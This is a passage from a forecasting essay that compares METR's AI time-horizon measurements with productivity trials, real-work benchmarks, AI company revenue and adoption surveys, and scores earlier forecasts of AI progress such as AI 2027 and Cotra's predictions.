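Even after the correction, Naam's criticism holds in one respect. An employer wants to know how much of the staff's work an agent can take over, and the staff are experts in that work. If METR's hours have to be divided by ten to get the staff's hours, the chart overstates useful autonomy by a factor of ten, even if METR measured everything correctly. METR makes nearly the same point when it says that a model with an 8-hour horizon can't do 8 hours of an experienced professional's daily work.

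Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's comparison to argue against a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's and Epoch's trends. That argument depends mostly on Naam's other claim, that horizons grow more slowly in real work than on tests. OpenAI's data give some support for this claim at 80% success and very little at 50%. The data cover seven months at one company whose mix of tasks was changing, so slower growth is a serious possibility but not yet an established trend.

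### How long agents run alone

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports what agents do between human messages. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and turns longer than about 42 minutes were rare, so most of the time people were giving short instructions and looking at the results.

Users changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving every action to watching for trouble, so fewer approvals don't mean that people have stopped supervising.

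Total running time is also a poor measure of autonomy, because it adds up the hours of every agent running at the same time. In October, OpenAI's agents worked about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days, which was possible only because many ran in parallel. Two-thirds of researchers ran at least four at once during busy periods. Ten agents that each need help after half an hour add up to five hours of running time, though none of them works alone for long.

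### Trials with programmers

Randomised trials can show whether this activity saves people time. METR ran one in early 2025 and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

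Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests, so the developers lost time in practice despite the model's respectable horizon. The setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their code so well that they could often make a change faster than they could explain it to the AI and check the result. The same advantage of context complicates Naam's comparison.

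METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks rather than risk having to work without AI. Those were presumably the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

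The developers' results improved as horizons rose, but by much less. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, while the returning developers went from losing a fifth of their time to saving about a fifth. The trials measured how much AI helped people, not how autonomous it was, and people can save only the time they would otherwise have spent on the parts an agent can do.

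### Freelance projects and simulated offices

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients had paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files and the freelancer's finished work. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version in place of the freelancer's.

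Manus, the best agent at the launch, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. METR's curve for GPT-5, then the strongest model on its chart, gives a success rate of about 21% for an 11-hour programming task. The agents of 2025 were therefore much worse at this work than at software tasks of the same length, partly because many of the projects involve drawings, video or three-dimensional models, which an agent can only judge by looking at them.

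That score is too old to describe the models of late 2026. Marcus guessed in May that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. A score of 10% would be four times the 2025 result, but clients would still reject nine projects in ten.

A newer test, GDPx, had a similar result. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it in November 2026, and the best model completed 12% of its tasks, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The tasks cover eleven fields, with a default time limit of eight hours. In one, the model works on a private equity fund's purchase of a snack company and must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law.

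SemiAnalysis designed the test that way because earlier ones left out much of the job. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, puts everything the model needs into the request, whereas an employee usually has to find out what matters first. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions. An agent could have a 40-hour horizon on those tasks and still fail an eight-hour assignment because it never opened the right file.

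The 12% figure has weaknesses too. Safety filters blocked some models on security, biology and alignment tasks, which lowered their scores even if they had the skill to do the work. SemiAnalysis chose the fields for their value and difficulty, and every field counts equally, so the average isn't an estimate of the share of ordinary office work that agents can do.

### Mathematical proofs

Some of the same systems produced mathematical results that few people would have expected from the figures above. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours (*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, The Korea Times, 2026). The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The institute requires a published solution and at least two years for mathematicians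 to examine it, so the result remains OpenAI's claim.

Google (2026) described a result with firmer verification. It reported on 31 August that teams of its agents had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. The proof of one, Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, runs to more than 40 pages and passed a check in Lean, a computer language for proofs. Lean's checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but they don't have to trust the agent's reasoning. Google mentions no such check for the other six.

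A low success rate matters much less when results can be checked automatically. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a proof in each attempt. If the attempts are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 will succeed, and a checking program will identify it. Without the program, somebody would have to read 100 plausible proofs to find about five correct ones. One correct proof is enough in mathematics, but an agent with the same success rate would be useless to a client who receives a single draft contract and can't tell whether it is sound.

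Retrying would help GPT-5 with only a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, those on which it had mixed results. It always passed another third and always failed the rest. With a perfect check on each attempt, retrying would solve nearly all of the mixed third and raise GPT-5's success rate on these tasks from about half to two-thirds.

Checks during the work matter as well. According to the opinion column in The Korea Times, AI has done best in programming, mathematics and weather forecasting because quick feedback keeps small errors from building up. In Ord's terms, an agent that can detect and undo a mistake no longer runs a constant risk of a fatal one. METR asked models to design AI tests, and its staff found none of them useful. No program could give the models quick feedback on those designs. Task length hardly explains the contrast with the Knuth proof, because designing a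 test is not obviously a longer job than writing a 40-page proof.

### Discounting a projected horizon

A forecaster can use these results to turn a projected horizon into an estimate of unsupervised work. If the 50% horizon doubles every 129 days from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it will reach about 500 hours at the end of 2027.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projected 50% horizon on METR's tasks | – | 500 hours |
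| Require 80% success | × 0.17 | 85 hours |
| Convert to real work at a company | ÷ 33 | 2.6 hours |

The factor of 0.17 is the average of the five ratios between METR's 80% and 50% horizons. The factor of 33 is Naam's gap at OpenAI. It already includes the difference between a newcomer's speed and an expert's, so dividing by another ten for context would count that difference twice. The result ranges from 1.2 hours, with the lowest ratio and Google's gap of 41, to 3.3 hours, with the highest ratio and OpenAI's gap.

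So the projection falls from 500 hours to two or three, measured by how long the tasks take someone who knows the work, and an agent would succeed at tasks of that length 80% of the time. If its failures were independent, an agent that had to complete three of these tasks in a row without supervision would get all three right about half the time.

The calculation assumes that the horizon grows as fast on real work as on the tests. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI instead grew from 16 minutes at the slow rate implied by the company's March and October figures, it would be about 27 minutes at the end of 2027. The forecaster should include that case in the range, but with less weight, because the rate comes from an extended curve and data from only two months.

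The 50% horizon is the better starting point where someone can easily check results and discard the bad ones. According to OpenAI's figures, it was 2.2 hours in October, about an eighteenth of METR's 40 hours for models such as Astra. Dividing 500 hours by 18 gives 28 hours, or most of a working week. The same model could therefore handle week-long tasks in a team that tests all of the model's work, but only two-hour tasks in an office that uses the work without reading it.

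## From capability to deployment

OpenAI's models kept improving in the autumn of 2026, but its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months earlier. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, takes these figures from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had introduced its GPT-6.2 models only on 17 November, which gave customers little time to react, and a billing error had temporarily lowered what it charged many of them. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that revenue grows in step with time horizons would have expected a rise of almost 40% in those two months. Deployment has its own trends, which forecasters have to project from deployment data.

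### Revenue, users and firms

| Series | Earlier value | Latest value | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion (July–September 2025) | $17 billion (July–September 2026) | Prospectus, unaudited quarter |
| Anthropic's run rate | $9 billion (end of 2025) | $81 billion (end of October 2026) | Company's own measure, unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion (2025) | About $50 billion (end of November 2026) | Latest value from a press report with no named source, unaudited |
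| ChatGPT's weekly users | 800 million (October 2025) | Over 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Company statement, unaudited |
| US firms using AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) | Official survey |
| Large firms scaling agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (August 2026) | Consultancy survey |

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October for a public sale of its shares and added its third-quarter results a week later, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but quarterly results are normally unaudited. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its 2025 ARR figure comes from its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as reported in Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

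A run rate scales current revenue up to a full year, and each company decides what counts as current. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue was $35 billion, $68 billion or $81 billion, depending on the method. The first figure covers the 12 months to September and comes from Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The second is four times third-quarter revenue, and the third is the October run rate in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. In an extreme example, Friar said that OpenAI's advertising had reached a $3 billion run rate on Cyber Monday, which multiplies one exceptional shopping day by 365. She warned against overselling the figure.

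Second-hand run rates are riskier still. In September, investors believed OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at about $50 billion. The investors had taken an August estimate of $40 billion and applied the 70% growth OpenAI had reported to them, without allowing for how OpenAI annualises its revenue. If 70% growth brought the figure to $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion.

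In ChatGPT's weekly user count, a person who asked one question counts as much as one who worked with it all day. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the figures OpenAI has disclosed, which rose from 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. At that pace, ChatGPT would have had about 2.6 billion weekly users a year later, more than twice the actual number, which OpenAI put at over 1.2 billion. OpenAI also overestimated how fast ChatGPT would grow. In late July 2026 it was still only approaching a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had originally planned to reach that number, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю*.

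Paying users have recently grown faster than total users. OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million business users in February 2026, and more than 100 million of both together in December. Their combined number grew about 1.7-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for weekly users.

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its survey covers all businesses with employees except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). The 18% and 22% in the table appear in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Comparable figures don't go back before November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking only about AI in producing goods or services and began asking about any business function. In Willison's *The U.S. Census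 Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a chart of the Bureau's data shows 7% to 13% of firms using AI in September 2025, depending on their size, and much higher shares after the change. Joining the two series would make the effect of the new wording look like a surge in AI use.

Other surveys find far more users. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* cites a US Chamber of Commerce finding that 66% of small businesses use AI. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), Goldman Sachs found 86% among graduates of its training programme for small businesses, who are not typical of small-business owners. The Census share is rising by about 6 points a year and at that pace would take more than seven years to reach the Chamber's figure. A forecast of "AI adoption" is therefore hard to interpret unless it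 names the survey it uses.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) covers companies with more than $1 billion in revenue and relies on their own judgment of whether they are "scaling" agents. The share that said they were rose by 13 points in a year, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

### Two projections

Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion a year later, according to *meet the father of claude*, an article by the investment firm InterCapital. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) also gives the $9 billion figure. Another year of ninefold growth would have taken the run rate to $81 billion at the end of 2026, and Anthropic reached that level about two months early.

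The close match is partly luck, because growth was much faster than projected at first and then slowed. Steady ninefold annual growth would have given a run rate of about $16 billion at the end of March and $56 billion at the end of October. The actual run rate was already $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion in late May. It then rose 1.7-fold by the end of October, a pace of about 3.7-fold a year.

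At the slower pace, the run rate would reach about $100 billion by the end of December. Investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), but Anthropic passed that level in October. Zvi quotes someone who had bet that the run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026, to $90 billion, and who now gave himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning.

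The same rule fails badly a year further out. A third ninefold year would mean a run rate of about $730 billion at the end of 2027, while PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's revenue target for all of 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion. A company about to sell shares has little reason to set a low target. Anthropic could meet this one from a run rate of $100 billion at the end of 2026 by doubling in 2027 and then not growing in 2028. Forecasts should therefore assume that the growth rate falls sharply, and I would be wary of any 2027 figure that depends on a single year's multiple.

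The share of firms using AI is changing slowly enough that the choice of curve barely matters. It rose 4 points in the eight months to July 2026, or half a point a month. At that rate, it would rise another 8.5 points over the next 17 months and reach about 31% in December 2027. On a logistic curve, the odds that a firm uses AI grow by a constant factor over equal periods. The odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in the same eight months, a factor of 1.28. Over 17 months that becomes a factor of 1.70, which takes the odds to 0.48 and the share to 32%. An exponential curve gives 34%.

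Rounding matters more, because a published rise from 18% to 22% could be a true rise of anywhere from 3 to 5 points, and extending it in a straight line gives 28% to 33%. Over the same 17 months, a time horizon that doubles every 129 days would grow 16-fold.

### Why spending grows faster than adoption

Suppose 180 of 1,000 firms use AI. Ten of them spend $1 million a year each, and the other 170 spend $1,000 each. A year later, 40 more firms have started using AI, also spending $1,000 each, and the ten big spenders now spend $9 million each. Adoption has risen from 18% to 22%, but total spending has grown almost ninefold.

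Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. By contrast, The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73% of the AI users in Goldman Sachs's survey used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Matching the revenue from those five customers would take more than nine million small businesses paying $100 a month.

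Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 twelve months earlier now spend about $900. Quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the year, so existing customers probably account for roughly three-quarters of the current total. New customers also contributed. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to more than 11,900 in September, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. But 10,000 more large customers would barely show up in a survey that represents every American employer.

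Weighting firms by number of employees narrows the gap a little. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article produced with AI assistance, cites a Census working paper in which 18% of firms used AI and those firms employed 32% of workers. Willison's chart also shows higher use among large firms, with 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees using AI in October 2026.

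Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much work AI does. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, so usage grew faster than revenue. Revenue may also include uses that wouldn't normally count as deployment. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers.

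Concentrated spending can fall as quickly as it rose. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, and that many have no long-term contract, so they could cut back at any time. If a firm drops one expensive project, its AI provider's revenue falls at once, but the firm still counts as an AI user.

### What slows firms down and what speeds them up

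Price per attempt is a poor guide to what a firm pays for finished work. Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $150 an hour, or $600. An agent uses $20 of computing per attempt, the person spends half an hour checking each result, and half the results pass. Each accepted result then costs $190. If only one in ten passes, it costs $950. Most of the cost is checking, so free computing would reduce the $190 only to $150. Better reliability, or work that a program can check, saves much more.

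METR has tried to measure the budget above which agents stop being cheaper than people. At this budget, which it calls the "expenditure horizon", an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The Decoder reports that the six models METR tested on the NanoGPT contest had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, while people had put in about $250,000 worth of work altogether. Those models are now several generations old, and the contest is only one task, but agents can clearly be more cost-effective than people on small jobs and less cost-effective on large ones.

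Firms also have to reorganise work before they gain much from AI. Only 15% of the businesses in Goldman Sachs's survey had fully integrated it into their core operations, and about three-quarters of those using AI had no formal policy for how staff should use it. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by a modest 1.4% over the following three years. The survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, so it is weak evidence about the newest agents.

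Liability gives firms a reason to keep people involved even when an agent is usually right. An auditor who signs a company's accounts is responsible for errors in them, even if software drafted the accounts. fasterplease argues in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that companies won't hand over control just because of a new record on METR's chart. Companies also worry about depending on a supplier. In a poll of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

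Products that include agents by default can speed adoption, because a firm no longer has to decide to adopt one. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously, watch a user's email and calendar, and browse websites on their own cloud computers. They are now on by default for companies on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, at no extra cost until mid-January 2027, and available to anyone who pays $20 a month, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A user still has to confirm every payment a dot makes. Defaults could raise the measured share of firms using agents within weeks, but a forecaster would need data on how often people give the agents real work.

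Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make buying easier by selling access to Claude through the cloud accounts their customers already have. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Alba, Torrence and Day (2026), in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*.

### More code than software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, yet their output has grown much less than their activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

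Some of the extra code may have improved releases without increasing their number, which a count of releases wouldn't capture. But flat downloads suggest that users didn't notice much improvement. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users for it.

These numbers also allow a rough check of Kwa's argument about Anthropic. The textbook model he used raises code to the power of one third, but an exponent of about 0.25 is needed to turn 2.8 times the activity into 1.3 times the releases. With that exponent, eight times as much code would multiply output by about 1.7 instead of 2.

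Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures reported by Mint. The increase reported for the second quarter was eightfold, but it used a different baseline, and a change in what the company counts might explain part of the difference. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but that depends on demand and computing capacity as well as on how much the engineers get done. For a deployment forecast, code and hours of agent activity are best treated as inputs.

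### The argument for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow deployment. It distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the spread takes decades because it depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the building and the work around it, which took about 40 years.

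Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for 1.5 hours a week, nearly 4% of a 40-hour week, which suggests that light use was still common in early 2026.

But software doesn't need a new building. A company can start using an agent immediately, and OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, so that people can send it work much as they would a colleague. If agents can fit into existing jobs in this way, firms can postpone the reorganisation that delayed electric factories. Large firms have bought quickly. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 spent at least $100,000 each with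 Anthropic in the year to September, but $100,000 is a trivial sum for a company of that size.

AI developers have adopted AI faster still. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Anthropic's staff build the tools they use, and they can test most results immediately and undo most mistakes. They also face strong competition. According to Zvi, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

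Law, medicine and government lack most of these advantages, so fast adoption at Anthropic is only weak evidence that they will adopt AI quickly. Even if the slow-diffusion argument is right, capabilities could still improve quickly. If AI companies are the fastest adopters, their models can keep improving while hospitals and law firms take years to adopt the previous ones. The gap between capability and deployment would then widen.

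Hanania writes that people who, like him, see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to capability curves. Those indicators don't clearly support their view. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, faster than METR's time horizons, while the Census share rose by half a percentage point a month. On present evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor look right about the typical firm but wrong, or at least too cautious, about the heaviest users.

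### Limits on supply

A capability trend also doesn't show whether customers can buy the models. Business Today reports that OpenAI withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards. Anthropic kept three finished models unreleased and, because of security concerns, delayed training another, according to The Indian Express. Both companies had also paused some training during the year.

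Governments can remove a model from the market with little warning. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models. It switched them off for everyone, which a software executive told ITPro was the only way to comply in time. Deployment of those models fell to zero even though their capabilities hadn't changed.

Availability also differs by region. Some subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland got dots only in December, more than two months after the launch. New laws could add to such delays, though the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties barely matter for a projection that ends in December 2027, unless firms hold back before they take effect. New York's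 RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Computing capacity also limits deployment. In the third quarter, Anthropic had to buy short-term capacity at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, which was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. NDTV Profit also reports that Anthropic's agents need more computing than its other products, so the spread of agents makes any shortage worse.

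A forecaster can represent restricted releases as a lag between the best model in existence and the best one on sale. If horizons double every 129 days, a constant lag of 129 days would mean that the best model on sale has half the horizon of the best in existence, but horizons would grow at the same rate for both. A lengthening lag would also slow growth among the models on sale. If the lag went from two months to six over a year, those models would make only eight months of progress in that year, and their horizons would double every 194 days. That is almost exactly METR's old long-run rate, so a forecaster who charted only public models could wrongly conclude that capabilities had slowed.

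## Comparing the projection with earlier forecasts and other forecasters

The January 2026 projection gave a time horizon of about 250 hours for November 2027, with an illustrative 80% range of 50 to 1,200 hours. Other people have published forecasts of AI progress since 2024, and enough of them can now be checked to judge whether that range is too narrow.

### What earlier forecasters predicted

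Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about 3.2-fold a year, and expected further gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents. He thought four years of such progress had taken models from the level of a preschool child (GPT-2) to a good high-school student (GPT-4), and that another jump of that size would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

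His estimates of the inputs have held up well. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year, faster than he assumed. He expected the largest training clusters to draw about a gigawatt around 2026, and the largest AI data centre was at 946 megawatts in September 2026. The claim about researchers is much harder to judge, because "strikingly plausible" isn't a probability and people disagree about what counts as doing a researcher's work.

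METR's projection was more cautious. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extended a seven-month doubling time and concluded that within five years AI could do many software tasks that take a person a month, if its results carried over to real software work. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, that doubling time gives a horizon of 167 hours (one working month) in mid-2029. However, METR noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

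*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which an AI company's agents take over its research and superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Developers slow down in one ending and race in the other. Many readers took the title as the date the writers expected. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

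The most likely year and the median year can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 50% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 74% chance that 2027 will end without the event. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long as the other contributors did.

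When Kokotajlo and his coauthors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised the figure to closer to 75%. At 65%, a year of real progress equals about eight months of progress in the scenario.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher whose early revision came up in the back-test, forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra said in Planned Obsolescence that she didn't take that number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

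Cotra had another reason for such a large revision. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, but a month-long project usually divides into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project while others did the pieces, and they might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubted this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months, but she thought it might work for enough software projects to make time horizons rise sharply.

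The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours by May, so the panel will be right only if the record grows by no more than 13% in the rest of the year.

### The record so far

The bottom of the table lists predictions that are too vague to score. Several verdicts depend on the second-hand estimate of about 40 hours for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

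| Forecast | Quantity | Prediction | Outcome or current standing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Power of the largest training cluster | About 1 gigawatt around 2026 | 946 megawatts in September 2026 | Very small |
| METR, March 2025 | Date of a one-month horizon at 50% | By March 2030 | About 40 hours in September 2026; one month by June 2027 on the recent trend | Probably too late |
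| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% in mid-2025 | 80.9% in November 2025 | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Pace of its measurable predictions for 2025 | 100% | About 65%, later nearer 75% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Time horizon in late 2026 | Months of work | About a work week at 50% | Too high |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in September | Too low |
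| Cotra, February 2026 | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours in September | Open, possibly too high |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Almost certainly too low |
| Kokotajlo's model, August 2026 | Speed-up of progress due to AI in November 2026 | Under 4% chance of 1.7 times or more | About 1.7 times, inferred from METR's estimates | Too low if METR is right |
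| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models doing an AI researcher's work | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 | People still direct the research | Can't be scored |
| Forum post, early 2026 | Growth of time horizons | Likely to slow in 2026 or 2027 | No clear slowdown by November 2026 | Can't be scored yet |

Naam read the *AI 2027* time horizon from a chart that accompanied the scenario. The prediction in the forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, would be easy to score if the post specified how much slower growth would have to be and over how many months.

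### Which way forecasters were wrong

Forecasters may tend to underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate real-world effects, and several rows support this. The time-horizon forecasts from METR's long-run trend, Cotra's January median and the institute's panel were all too low. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

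But *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on benchmarks. No model had reached its forecast score on SWE-bench Verified by November 2025, and its forecast time horizons were far longer than those METR measured. Whether forecasts were too high or too low depended more on the forecasters' methods than on whether they were predicting test scores or real-world effects. Forecasts based on METR's slow long-run average were too low, and those based on an accelerating curve were too high. A constant doubling time fitted to the models released since 2023 would have been more accurate than either.

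The real-world half of the pattern is also doubtful. If METR's findings at Anthropic are right, AI was speeding up AI research in November 2026 as much as *AI 2027* predicted it would about five months later. Yet at 75% of the scenario's pace, the 19 months since publication would have brought only about 14 months of its measurable progress. On these figures, *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly models would improve but underestimated how much they would help researchers. This may be because fairly limited agents are already very useful to people who can check their work, or because METR's estimate is too high.

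Forecasts of deployment have also been both too high and too low. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users at least seven months later than OpenAI expected, while Anthropic's revenue had by October already exceeded investors' forecast for the end of 2026.

This record consists of about ten predictions by a handful of people, many of whom know one another and use METR's data. The predictions also aren't a random sample, because readers remember bold forecasts and forecasters are more likely to write about a prediction that failed within weeks than about one that came true. If frontier progress had been slow in 2026, the same table would contain more forecasts that were too high. The record is therefore a poor basis for shifting the middle of a projection up or down, but it is useful for judging how large the errors can be.

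### How wide a range should be

Measured in doublings, an outcome of 40 hours against a forecast of 24 is an error of 0.74, which is log₂(40/24).

Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon gives about 6 hours for early September 2026. The reported horizon is 40 hours, 2.7 doublings higher after only a year and a half. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days, they will reach about 76 hours at the end of December, 1.7 doublings above Cotra's January median. At the same growth rate, the 80% horizon would rise from the 3.1-hour record to about 13 hours, 1.9 doublings above the panel's forecast.

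Cotra's range from the 20th to the 80th percentile covered 1.4 doublings. If her forecast is normally distributed in doublings, a result of 76 hours would lie at about its 97th percentile. A year-end projection using the earlier simulation's inputs has a median of 45 hours and a 60% range of about 24 to 83 hours. That range would just include 76 hours, but the projection has an advantage because its inputs were chosen after the strong results of 2026.

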